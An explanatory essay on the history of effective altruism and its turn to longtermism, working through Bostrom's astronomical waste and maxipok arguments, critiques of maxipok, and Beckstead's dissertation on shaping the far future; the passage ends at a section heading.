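# How effective altruism took up the far future, longtermism and AI risk

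## What was effective altruism before it took up the far future?

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most, and the movement around that project. It took shape in the late 2000s among a small number of donors and academics, mainly in New York and Oxford, who wanted to know which charities do the most for the world's poor. Over the next fifteen years, many of its leaders came to believe that the most is at stake in the far future, thousands to billions of years from now, and that preventing a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence is among the best ways to influence it. William MacAskill (2020), a philosopher who helped found the movement, told a Harvard audience that his biggest realisation in ten years was longtermism, the view that one of today's main moral priorities is to make the long-term future go better.

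The early work gave little hint of this. It concerned malaria, intestinal worms and the price of eye surgery.

### The founding organisations

GiveWell came first. It began with eight friends who worked in finance and were trying, in their spare time, to work out where to give. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, charities published little about whether their programmes worked, and the private foundations the friends approached refused to share what they knew. In 2007 two of the eight, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and took up the question full time. While other charity raters looked mostly at administrative and fundraising costs, GiveWell asked how many lives a programme saves or improves per dollar. It published its reasoning in full and recommended only a few charities. In March 2014 it had four, according to *The Effective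 Altruism Handbook* (ed. Ryan Carey, 2015): one handed out mosquito nets, one gave cash to poor households and two treated parasitic worms.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord became interested in global poverty through an essay assignment, then committed to living on a limited income and giving away most of what he earned. He, his wife Bernadette Young, then a physician in training, and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in November 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. It started with 23 members, and Ord recalled in a talk excerpted by Giving What We Can (2019) that people kept telling him no one was really going to do this. Within a year it had 64 members and $21 million in pledges.

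Benjamin Todd, then an Oxford student, heard Ord speak, signed the pledge about a week later and became the first member from outside the founders' circle. He reasoned that if some charities did a thousand times more good than others, the same presumably held for careers. He and MacAskill gave a joint talk on the question in February 2011. In an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in 2022, Todd recalled that perhaps 25 people came and about six changed careers. One listener urged MacAskill to start an organisation. It began as High Impact Careers and by the autumn had become 80,000 Hours. Todd explained on EconTalk (2026) that the name refers to the length of a typical career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The press took most interest in "earning to give", the idea that a banker who donates heavily may do more good than a doctor or a charity worker. Todd's half of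 the original talk, on research, government and advocacy, got much less attention.

The two Oxford groups needed a joint legal body to hire staff, and the body needed a name. Until then they had usually called people like themselves "super-hardcore do-gooders", as MacAskill (2014) recalls in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*. In December 2011, seventeen people voted and chose Centre for Effective Altruism over candidates such as Big Visions Network. MacAskill had expected the name to stay on legal paperwork. One of the voters was Nick Beckstead, a philosopher whose doctoral dissertation would soon argue for putting the far future first.

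### Why the choice of charity seemed to matter so much

Ord (2013), in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, imagines a budget of $40,000 for fighting blindness. In the United States, that pays for one guide dog, including training for the dog and its owner. In Africa, it pays for operations for trachoma, an infection that turns the eyelids inward until the lashes scrape the eye. Ord assumed that each operation costs $7.14 and that 77% succeed, so treating both eyes costs less than $20 per person cured. The budget could therefore provide one blind person with a guide dog or cure more than 2,000 people of blindness, and choosing the dog would lose about 99.95% of the good the money could do.

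The post *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017) pointed out two errors in the example. The operation prevents blindness rather than curing it, and not everyone who has the operation would have gone blind. GiveWell (2009) had already worked through the second problem on its blog. Assuming that half of the cases recur and only 5% of patients would go blind, it put the cost at well over $1,000 per case of blindness averted. Karnofsky added that other estimates implied one case averted for every 6 to 20 successful operations. In the comments on the 2017 post, Ord's wife, by then a specialist in infectious diseases, defended a figure of about $100.

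The $40,000 price of one guide dog would prevent 400 cases of blindness at $100 each, or 40 at $1,000 each. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who had used the example in a TED talk, conceded that he should have said "preventing" but replied that the point would be just as strong at 40. He was right about the choice between the dog and the operations, but the headline ratio had been between 5 and 50 times too high, and it had circulated for years among people who took pride in checking such figures.

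Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention*, reports that effective altruists have mostly moved on to comparisons with better evidence. One compares what rich countries will spend to save a life with the cost of saving one by funding mosquito nets. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, puts the first figure at over $1 million, and Kaufman puts the second at around $5,000, a ratio of about 200 to 1.

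Ord also drew on a much larger set of numbers, a standard reference work's cost-effectiveness estimates for 108 health interventions in developing countries. Health economists measure such effects in disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of life lost to early death, or a longer period of disability, depending on its severity. The worst intervention averted 0.02 DALYs per $1,000, the median 5 and the best 300. Moving money from the median to the best would multiply its effect by 60, and moving it from the worst to the best would multiply it by 15,000. Ord allowed for error by supposing that the best were ten times worse than they looked and the worst ten times better, which still left a factor of 150. Todd concedes that the original analysis overstated the top result, though the leading interventions stayed at the top after correction.

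Anyone who ranks 108 rough estimates and picks the highest will tend to pick one that is too high, because errors that inflate an estimate also raise its rank. GiveWell responded by rechecking the estimates, which was possible at least in global health, and in 2011 it found major errors in the same reference work.

### Why the search went beyond global health

Todd writes that the health figures led him and his colleagues to an obvious question: if a little research could find ways to do 10 or 100 times more good, might a bit more effort find something even better? Whether a group asks that question, and how far it follows the answer, depends on what it is willing to compare.

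Effective altruists gave equal weight to people's wellbeing wherever they lived, so a year of health was worth as much in Malawi as in Manchester. Singer has long asked his students whether they would wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it meant muddying their clothes and missing a class. They all say yes. He then asks whether it would matter if the child were in another country and just as easy to save, and virtually all agree that distance and nationality make no moral difference. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, defines this impartiality precisely. On his definition, two worlds that contain the same people are equally good if each person in the first has a counterpart in the second with the same wellbeing, regardless of who occupies which position.

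They were also prepared to compare safe bets with long shots, and for this they used expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes of an act, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a donor has $100,000. Spent on mosquito nets at $5,000 per life, it saves about 20 people. Suppose that the same money could go to a research project with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 99% chance of saving no one. The expected value of the project is

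0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 100 lives,

five times that of the nets, even though the project will almost certainly achieve nothing. If the true chance is 0.1%, the expected value falls to 10 lives and the nets win. Everything turns on a probability that no trial has measured.

Early effective altruists did reason this way about ordinary subjects. In a chapter of Carey's handbook, the researcher Carl Shulman notes that malaria killed 781,000 people in 2009, so work that ended the disease one day sooner would save 2,139 lives. No experiment could show that a particular scientist's work had ended malaria a day sooner. GiveWell, by contrast, chose as top charities only those whose programmes researchers had studied rigorously and repeatedly. Hardly any project about the distant future could meet that standard. MacAskill's definition is looser, requiring evidence and careful reasoning. He gives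 the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries as an example of a question that randomised trials cannot answer but that effective altruists may still investigate.

The last commitment was a willingness to change one's mind about which cause area to support. A cause area is a broad problem, such as global health or AI risk, to which donors give money or workers devote their careers. MacAskill derives this willingness from the other commitments, arguing that someone who wants to do the most good and counts everyone equally has no reason to stay focused on poverty if work on another problem would do more good. In 2013, he called the movement's existing projects "just our current best guesses".

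### From distance to time

The pond argument needs only a small change to include people who are not yet born. Todd borrows an example that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone leaves broken glass in a forest and a child later steps on it. Most people say that leaving the glass is no less bad if the child steps on it a hundred years from now. If a cut foot matters as much in a century as it does today, it is hard to see why it would matter less in two centuries, or in ten thousand. Todd calculates that 100 million years would hold a million generations, at one generation per century. Any problem that affects them all would be far larger than one that affects only the present.

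The analogy works, but only for people like the child in the forest, who will exist whatever anyone does with the glass. Human extinction is different because it determines whether there are any future people at all. MacAskill's formal condition compares only worlds that contain the same individuals, so it does not settle whether a world with a million more generations is better than one without them. He deliberately leaves that question open. A person can be perfectly impartial between the living and the unborn and still deny that the world is worse for lacking people who never come to exist. Philosophers call this denial a person-affecting view, and much of the later argument is about whether it can be defended.

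Time also removes the check that had caught the trachoma error. Doctors can follow up their patients. Nobody can follow up the year 3000.

### The people already working on the far future

Some people had reached these questions another way before GiveWell opened, by studying existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. AI risk is the risk of an existential or global catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence.

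Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects and the threats to them. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and prolific writer on rationality, had helped to start what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which for most of its history has worked on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruist" once in 2007, four years before the Oxford vote. Funding came later, mostly through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell Labs and that Karnofsky helped to lead until 2023.

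These circles overlapped from early on, so some people in effective altruism always thought about the far future, but for a time poverty was plainly the movement's main focus. In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, listed the movement's focus areas roughly by size and visibility. He put poverty reduction first, building the movement itself second, and the far future third.

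The main events from then to now, with the papers that came before, run as follows:

- 2002–2003: Bostrom defines existential risk, then publishes "Astronomical Waste", on what humanity loses for as long as it leaves the resources of space unused.
- 2007–2011: GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours start work, and the movement gets its name.
- 2013–2014: Beckstead completes his dissertation, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brings AI risk to a wide readership.
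- 2015–2017: Open Philanthropy takes up AI risk and separates from GiveWell. MacAskill and Ord introduce the word "longtermism" around the end of this period.
- 2020–2022: Ord publishes *The Precipice* and MacAskill *What We Owe the Future*. Three months after the second book the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had become a leading funder of longtermist work, goes bankrupt.
- 2024–2025: Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute, 80,000 Hours turns its main attention to AI, and Open Philanthropy renames itself Coefficient Giving.
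- 2026: Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives through GiveWell and describes AI safety as becoming a separate movement, many of whose recruits come to it because of AI and not because of effective altruism.

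## How does the astronomical waste argument lead to reducing existential risk?

Parfit (1984) ends *Reasons and Persons* by asking readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is plainly the best outcome and the death of everyone the worst. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He expected most people to think the opposite.

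Parfit argues that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. The world had nearly five billion people in 1984, so the war with survivors would kill about 4.7 billion, and killing everyone would add only about 50 million deaths. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would take up less than half a second. Survivors could continue that history, so Parfit's argument assumes that they would recover. If 50 million people on a ruined planet could never rebuild, the difference in how bad the two wars are would be much smaller.

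He expected two groups with little else in common to agree. Classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that future people would have had. Others, who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, would mourn the achievements still to come. So the comparison does not depend on counting future lives, as Bostrom's argument would nineteen years later.

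### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with stars that are burning while nobody uses their energy. Astronomical waste is his term for the worthwhile lives lost in the meantime. (Later writers often use it for the loss caused by extinction, which is confusing, since Bostrom's point is that the waste matters much less than the extinction.)

To estimate the waste he took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and put the number of its stars at 10¹³. Published designs for computers built around a star suggested that each could support 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. The number of simulated minds that could run at once is therefore

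10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10³⁸ fewer lives. That is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Bostrom's second estimate counts only biological humans, so it doesn't depend on whether simulated minds would have experiences. Ten billion people around each star would make 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would then lose more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. By comparison, Shulman had calculated that ending malaria a day sooner would save 2,139 lives. Bostrom did not insist on the exact figures, because his argument required only that they be huge.

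### From speed to safety

If each second of delay means ten trillion fewer lives, hardly any charity could compete with speeding up economic growth or science. Bostrom raises this conclusion but rejects it, because a civilisation can also fail to reach the stars at all.

The trade-off takes only a little algebra. Suppose that a settled supercluster would produce the same value every year for T years, and that humanity will get there with probability p. A delay of d years costs p × d years' worth of that value. Raising the probability by a small amount Δ gains Δ × T. The longest delay worth accepting is therefore about Δ × T ÷ p. Galaxies last for billions of years, so take T to be one billion, let Δ be one percentage point, and suppose that p is close to 1:

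0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years.

If humanity has only a 50% chance of surviving, the same one-percentage-point cut in risk would make up for a delay of nearly 20 million years. A policy could realistically delay technology by only years or decades, so any measurable effect on the risk matters far more than the delay.

The number of lives per year appears on both sides of the comparison between safety and speed, so it cancels. Safety beats speed by the same margin whether the future holds ten billion people at a time or 10³⁸ minds, and only the length of that future affects the margin. The enormous populations matter when comparing existential risk reduction with everything else a person might do with money or time. On that question, Bostrom concluded from the size of the stakes alone that, for utilitarians, existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Karnofsky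 later objected that this leaves out how much other people are already doing.

### What the sum assumes

One assumption is that value adds up. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time and treats the area under the curve as the value of the whole future. A future a thousand times longer is then a thousand times better, other things being equal. This framework fits several theories besides utilitarianism, including some that give less weight to each extra person alive at the same time. It does not fit a theory that values the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, or one on which each extra life matters less the more people have already existed. Bostrom makes a weaker assumption than Ord, that some significant part of what is good adds up. He also assumes that future lives would be worth living, because a civilisation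 able to settle a supercluster could presumably make them so.

The argument depends more on how it treats time. Bostrom remarks that astronomical waste would remain an enormous loss even with some discounting of future goods, but even a small discount rate greatly reduces how much delay is worth accepting to lower the risk. If wellbeing counts for 1% less with each year that passes, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay. At 0.1%, it is worth ten years. The famous figure of ten million years requires a yearly discount rate of about one part in a billion. Most moral philosophers, as Ord notes, reject discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later, and so did economists such as Frank Ramsey and Arthur Pigou. But a constant yearly chance of catastrophe has the same effect on the calculation as a discount rate, so the figure also assumes that humanity will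 be almost perfectly safe once it is through the present danger.

Ord has since questioned how much is lost through delay. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines moving all of civilisation's progress forward by a year. If humanity's end has a fixed date, such as when its last usable star burns out, humanity gives up a year at today's quality of life and gains a year at the final, probably much higher, quality. But if humanity ends through something it invents, the end also comes a year earlier, so people reach the good years sooner but have one year fewer in total. In Bostrom's account, delay causes a loss because the stars burn down whether or not anyone is there. If humanity is more likely to end through its own inventions, delay loses less than he supposed, or nothing, and the case for putting safety before speed is stronger.

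### If only existing people count

All of this assumes that a life that never begins is a loss. Parfit (2017) thought principles that deny this "deeply mistaken", and Beckstead would argue against them at length in his dissertation. Bostrom instead asked what follows if those principles are right.

If nobody now alive will live to see space settled, existing people would lose the rest of their lives in an extinction, which Bostrom put at about 40 years each for six billion people. That loss of 240 billion years of life would be a vast disaster, but he placed it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian would have to work out case by case where they could do the most good.

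Bostrom then argued that nobody should put the chance of living that long below about 1%, because technological forecasts have a poor record and a breakthrough against ageing might come within decades. If people alive today might enjoy extremely long and rich lives, they have a great deal to lose both from extinction and from dying of old age before such lives become possible. Total utilitarianism always favours safety when it conflicts with speed, but the person-affecting view has to balance the two, because the present generation gains nothing if humanity reaches the stars after they are dead.

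More than two decades later he put numbers on this. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that AI far more capable than humans could cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between building it at once and never building it, and x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it lengthens the average life when

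(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result leans heavily on the 1,400. If the technology added only 20 years, the same sum would tolerate a risk of no more than a third. When Bostrom lets people wait while safety research makes progress, the best delay is usually a few years at most.

The 2003 essay's reasoning would justify waiting ten million years to reduce risk by one percentage point, whereas the reasoning in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* would justify a gamble with a 97% chance of failure. Bostrom does not claim that the later paper's view is the right one. He explained when posting it that he had planned to analyse the question from the impersonal side as well, and he warned that the paper leaves out other important factors. The two results show that people who agree about the technology can still reach opposite practical conclusions if they hold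 different views about unborn people.

### Maxipok

For those who do count future people, Bostrom condensed the argument into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which he restated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Under this rule, impartial altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom accepted that there are other moral ends.

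The 2013 paper also spelled out what counts as a catastrophe of this kind. Its yardstick is technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. There are four ways to fail:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover. Parfit's war belongs here if the surviving 1% cannot rebuild.
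- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal form that it can never put right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for ever.

Bostrom's arithmetic in this paper is more modest than in 2003. It takes Parfit's billion years, leaves out space travel and simulated minds, and assumes that the Earth can support a billion people at a time. With lives of about a century, that makes

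10⁹ people × 10⁷ centuries = 10¹⁶ future lives.

Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. Saving that many people with mosquito nets, at $5,000 a life, would cost $500 billion. This comparison assumes that creating a life is as valuable as saving one. Nobody could ever detect such a small change in the probability of extinction, so a donor who acts on the estimate relies entirely on the reasoning behind it.

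### Is the future all or nothing?

Under maxipok, all that matters about the future is whether a catastrophe spoils it. The most developed challenge to this view comes from Forethought, a research organisation whose authors, including MacAskill, share Bostrom's concern for the far future.

MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, imagine that small terrorist groups have weapons able to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% worse at all later times. They split the effect of any act into two parts. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe without the act, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. P₁ and K₁ are the same quantities with the act. The gain from acting is

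(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

With K₀ set at 1, the world government scores 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1), or 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. Maxipok still favors it, because the rule depends only on the 0.01, which is positive.

An altruist could safely ignore effects like that 0.05 if they hardly ever arose. An assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy would guarantee this. Under Dichotomy, possible futures cluster near worthless or near some very high value, with little in between, and nothing anyone does can move them out of the clusters. Bostrom had conceded that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad. He suggested that they might, because civilisations that are good enough to begin with may all drift towards the best course over time, as a planet's gravity pulls in whatever comes close enough.

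MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid hearing the argument. This seems right, because long life and great power give a ruler the means to improve but not the motive.

Another defence of Dichotomy puts a ceiling on value. Few people would trade a world where a hundred billion people live free and happy lives on a restored Earth for a 99.9% risk of extinction and a small chance of something even better. This suggests that such a world is already close to the ceiling, in which case most decent futures would end up near it too. But suffering does not seem to have a matching floor, since a hell ten times the size seems about ten times as bad. (Parfit objected to the same asymmetry in 1984.) With about 10²² star systems within reach, even a minuscule chance that someone fills them with misery would outweigh all the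 good below the ceiling. Human survival would then be bad in expectation, so this defence cannot support maxipok.

The defence of Dichotomy that MacAskill and Assadi take most seriously is that the best use of matter and energy may be a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. Any future that missed it would then be close to worthless by comparison. The evidence for this is limited and mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. They argue that Dichotomy would fail even if the best use were that much better, because different groups may divide up space and only some of them may pursue it. The total value could then fall anywhere from nothing to the maximum,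 depending on how much of space those groups control.

One reader of *Against Maxipok*, the short version posted for discussion, pointed out that with a vast number of groups the differences would average out. Most futures would then be about equally good, and the priority would be to survive until the division. This argument supports maxipok only if nobody can shift the average, for example by influencing who gets what at the start.

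A believer in maxipok can give up Dichotomy and argue instead that the effects of anything short of existential catastrophe fade in the long run. MacAskill and Assadi answer that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since it can copy itself and check the copies, and that whoever first holds a star system may be able to defend it permanently. In their judgement, lasting arrangements like these are at least as likely to arise this century as extinction. They add that anyone who believes only extinction has long-run effects should stop worrying about AI on long-term grounds, because an AI that replaced humanity would carry on a civilisation of human origin.

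### Surviving and flourishing

Altruists could instead try to improve the futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) treats the value of the future as the product of two numbers. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future, and Flourishing is how good the future will be if humanity does avoid it, as a share of the best feasible future. For illustration, MacAskill sets Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, close to his own views. Removing all the risk of a nearly worthless future would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

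The ratio depends heavily on the 10% figure. If Flourishing were 50%, the ratio would fall to 4, and at 80% the two problems would be the same size. Also, nobody can solve either problem completely, and it is much clearer how to make a pandemic less likely than how to make the next million years more just. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view. He claims only that work on Flourishing is "in the same ballpark" as work on Surviving. His examples of Flourishing work include preventing small groups from seizing power, giving AI good values as well as making it obedient, and carefully deciding what rights digital minds should have and who should own space.

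Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition covers any permanent and drastic loss of potential, which would include a future that achieves only a tenth of what it could have. Another reader of *Against Maxipok* argued roughly that most of the permanent arrangements worth fearing would eliminate over nine-tenths of the future's value, so they already count as existential catastrophes and preventing them already falls under maxipok. The same reader objected that a rule of thumb does not fail because someone can construct an exception, and that critics have to offer a rule that works better in practice.

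Another commenter explained why maxipok has an advantage on that test. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. MacAskill proposes to avoid that disagreement by aiming for what he calls viatopia, a condition in which society has not settled on any final goal but can still find its way to a very good one. He expects viatopia to require a very low level of existential risk.

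## What did Beckstead's dissertation add to the argument?

Thirteen years before MacAskill and Assadi criticised maxipok, Beckstead (2013) denied that it follows from Bostrom's argument. He did so in his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Bostrom commented on early drafts and MacAskill read every chapter. Bostrom's 2003 paper was only a few pages long and addressed mainly to utilitarians. In nearly 200 pages, Beckstead worked out what the argument has to assume and whether non-utilitarians could accept it. A short version appeared in 2019 as a chapter in an Oxford University Press collection on effective altruism.

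The argument runs as follows:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If it may, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things that humanity could do would be expected to shape the course of that future to a degree that is not ridiculously small. (Making the future one millionth better counts.)
4. If the future is that valuable and people can shape it to that degree, then what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for its general course.
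5. So that is what matters most.

"Humanity" here includes any successors worth caring about. The thesis concerns only which outcomes are better and leaves open how much the present generation has to sacrifice for them. Beckstead was not very confident in it, but he thought that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

### Adding up the centuries

To value a whole history, he cuts it into long periods, such as centuries, scores each one and adds up the scores. This requires four assumptions:

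- Period Independence: how much a good period adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other periods.
- Additionality: a period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one.
- Temporal Impartiality: a period is worth the same whenever it comes.
- Risk Neutrality: an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

A total utilitarian accepts all four, but someone who cares about equality, justice or achievement can accept them too, if these values count within each period and not across periods.

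The worked example starts from some deliberately cautious odds. Beckstead gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. If it does, he gives it at least a 1% chance of settling other stars and lasting 100 trillion years, until the last of them burn out. The expected length of the future is then at least

0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years.

Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is therefore worth

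0.000001 × 10 billion years = 10,000 years,

or 100 centuries. The sure benefit on the other side is enormous by ordinary standards: the present century goes twice as well as it otherwise would, for the whole world. That adds the value of one century. If future centuries are on average as good as this one, the tiny cut in risk is worth 100 times as much.

Almost all of the 10 billion years comes from settling other stars. Without that, a 1% chance of a billion years gives 10 million expected years. The cut in risk is then worth 10 years, and the sure benefit is worth ten times as much. The odds are minimums, and a 10% chance of lasting a billion years would make the two equal. But anyone who thinks interstellar settlement is impossible has no reason to accept the factor of 100. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Beckstead said he could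 have defended this part more thoroughly, but had feared philosophers would complain that it "isn't philosophy".

### Trajectory changes

Beckstead pictures the world's trajectory as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. Speeding up development moves the world along the same curves sooner. A trajectory change alters the curves themselves, and Beckstead is interested in changes that last for a very long time. Thomas Edison only sped things up, because someone else would have invented the light bulb if he hadn't. The US Constitution is a better candidate for a trajectory change, because a particular group of men wrote it, it could easily have been different and it is hard to amend. Preventing extinction is the most extreme trajectory change.

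This is why he did not accept maxipok. A lasting shift in values or political institutions might make the whole future a hundredth or a millionth better without involving anything close to an existential catastrophe. In the worked example, making the future one millionth better and cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million are each worth 10,000 years. Which to work on then depends on which is easier, and he saw no clear reason why reducing existential risk would always be easier.

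Beckstead nevertheless called reducing existential risk potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future. Reducing this risk helps even if people know very little about what the future will be like, and neither markets nor governments have much incentive to do it. Smaller trajectory changes are hard to target, and he remarked that no one could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life.

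Ordinary good deeds complicate the picture, because they have ripple effects. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, the child benefits first, but the parents also gain free time, the child grows up to be more productive, and other people benefit in turn. Enough of this speeds up development, which may change the risk of extinction. Beckstead supposes a 1% chance this century of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1% chance that this kills everyone. If getting through the century's development in 99 years cuts the chance of war by a hundredth, the gain is

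0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 10 billion years = 100 years,

from speeding things up by one. He was open to someone else's estimate showing a loss of 100 years instead, and thought only that the effects were unlikely to cancel out. That is a weak guide for a donor, who needs to know which way the effect goes.

Beckstead left open whether targeted or broad attempts to shape the far future are better. Targeted attempts aim at a particular effect, such as deflecting an asteroid. Broad attempts, such as improving education for talented young people, rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee. The thesis therefore does not by itself favour unusual projects.

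It now seemed to Beckstead that saving a life in a rich country was substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. But mosquito nets save lives for about a 200th of what rich countries will spend, so the ripple effects of saving a life in a rich country would have to be some 200 times as large before they changed where a donor should give.

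### Do people who may never exist count for less?

Anyone who holds a strict person-affecting view will reject Additionality. The usual argument, which goes back to the philosopher Jan Narveson in 1967, starts from the premise that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. The second premise is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because someone who never exists cannot be worse off. So adding a happy person does not make an outcome better.

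Beckstead replies that the same reasoning would show that creating a child who will know only pain makes nothing worse. Most defenders therefore want an asymmetry, on which miserable new lives make an outcome worse but happy new lives don't make it better. This has odd results. Suppose a woman can have either a child with a 99.99% chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01% chance of a life not worth living, or a child certain to have a life that is neither good nor bad. The asymmetry implies that she should have the second child, because having the first could make the outcome worse but not better. By the same logic, extinction is better than a future in which all but a few people flourish. And if everyone cheerfully agreed to have no more children, and lived a little better as a result, the end of humanity would not be a loss.

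Defenders have several answers. The philosopher Melinda Roberts argues that a child who suffers is a victim with a complaint, while a child who never exists has none. Beckstead sees no reason why victims should count when beneficiaries do not. Another answer is to judge the child's overall prospects instead of each possible outcome, so that the woman may take the very good gamble. Beckstead objects that the act would then count as neutral even though it could turn out badly and could not turn out well.

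A more moderate defender can give some weight to happy new lives. Suppose that they count for 5% and miserable ones count in full, and score a flourishing life at 100 and a terrible one at −100. A child with a 95% chance of flourishing then has a value of

0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.75 − 5 = −0.25,

which is worse than a neutral life. Counting the suffering of future people at 5% as well avoids this, but then it would be better to let a disease strike nearly 20 times as many children later than to let it strike children alive today. Beckstead adds that even a weight of 1% would leave the far future very important. On his own minimum odds, though, a weight of 1% turns the hundredfold advantage into a tie, so he needs more generous odds here.

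Beckstead is most troubled by the case of a philanthropist who can either restore the sight of ten people or pay couples to have ten extra children with good lives. Nearly everyone would choose to help the ten blind people. That choice is hard to explain if new lives count in full, since the children would get sight and everything else in life as well. Beckstead accepts this as a drawback of his view and argues that rival views have more drawbacks.

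He keeps score this way because he thinks moral intuitions are unreliable, above all about vast and unfamiliar situations. Human extinction is such a situation, yet he relies on intuitions about it to reject person-affecting views. A defender of those views who does not mind a painless and voluntary end to humanity can accept that result. His cases about a single child are harder to dismiss, and they are the stronger part of his argument. He conceded to Muehlhauser that he had dwelt on the failures of intuition and neglected those of the theories meant to correct it, like someone who criticises markets without mentioning the failings of governments.

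### Could there already have been enough good centuries?

A critic can instead reject Period Independence and hold that further flourishing matters less and less. The total value may then have a ceiling, or it may keep rising without limit but ever more slowly.

Beckstead imagines that world leaders have decided to build a system for deflecting asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that a great many people lived wonderful lives long ago in a region that nobody can now reach. If good periods lose value as they accumulate, this discovery makes the system less worth building, which seems absurd. Putting a ceiling on total value creates a further problem. After 100 trillion years of civilisation, the total would be so close to the ceiling that settling one last planet for another billion years could hardly make things better, but could still make them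 worse if the settlement went wrong. It would be best to leave the planet empty, however good its prospects.

Defenders can point out that settling a last planet seems more important to a billion-year-old civilisation, whose span it would double, than to one that has already lasted 100 trillion years. Beckstead suspects that this intuition comes from a habit of thinking in proportions. In a 1997 experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, people preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. Beckstead admits that only more tests could show whether the same habit explains the intuition about the planet.

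Defenders can also answer the asteroid case by ignoring whatever no one can influence. This fails as a claim about value, because enormous suffering is bad wherever it happens. It is more plausible as a rule for making decisions, but then the best choice is no longer simply the one with the best outcome.

Diminishing value would defeat the thesis only if later periods became nearly worthless within a time that is short on a cosmic scale. If they kept a tenth of their value, the factor of 100 in the worked example would fall to about 10.

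### The paradox of long shots

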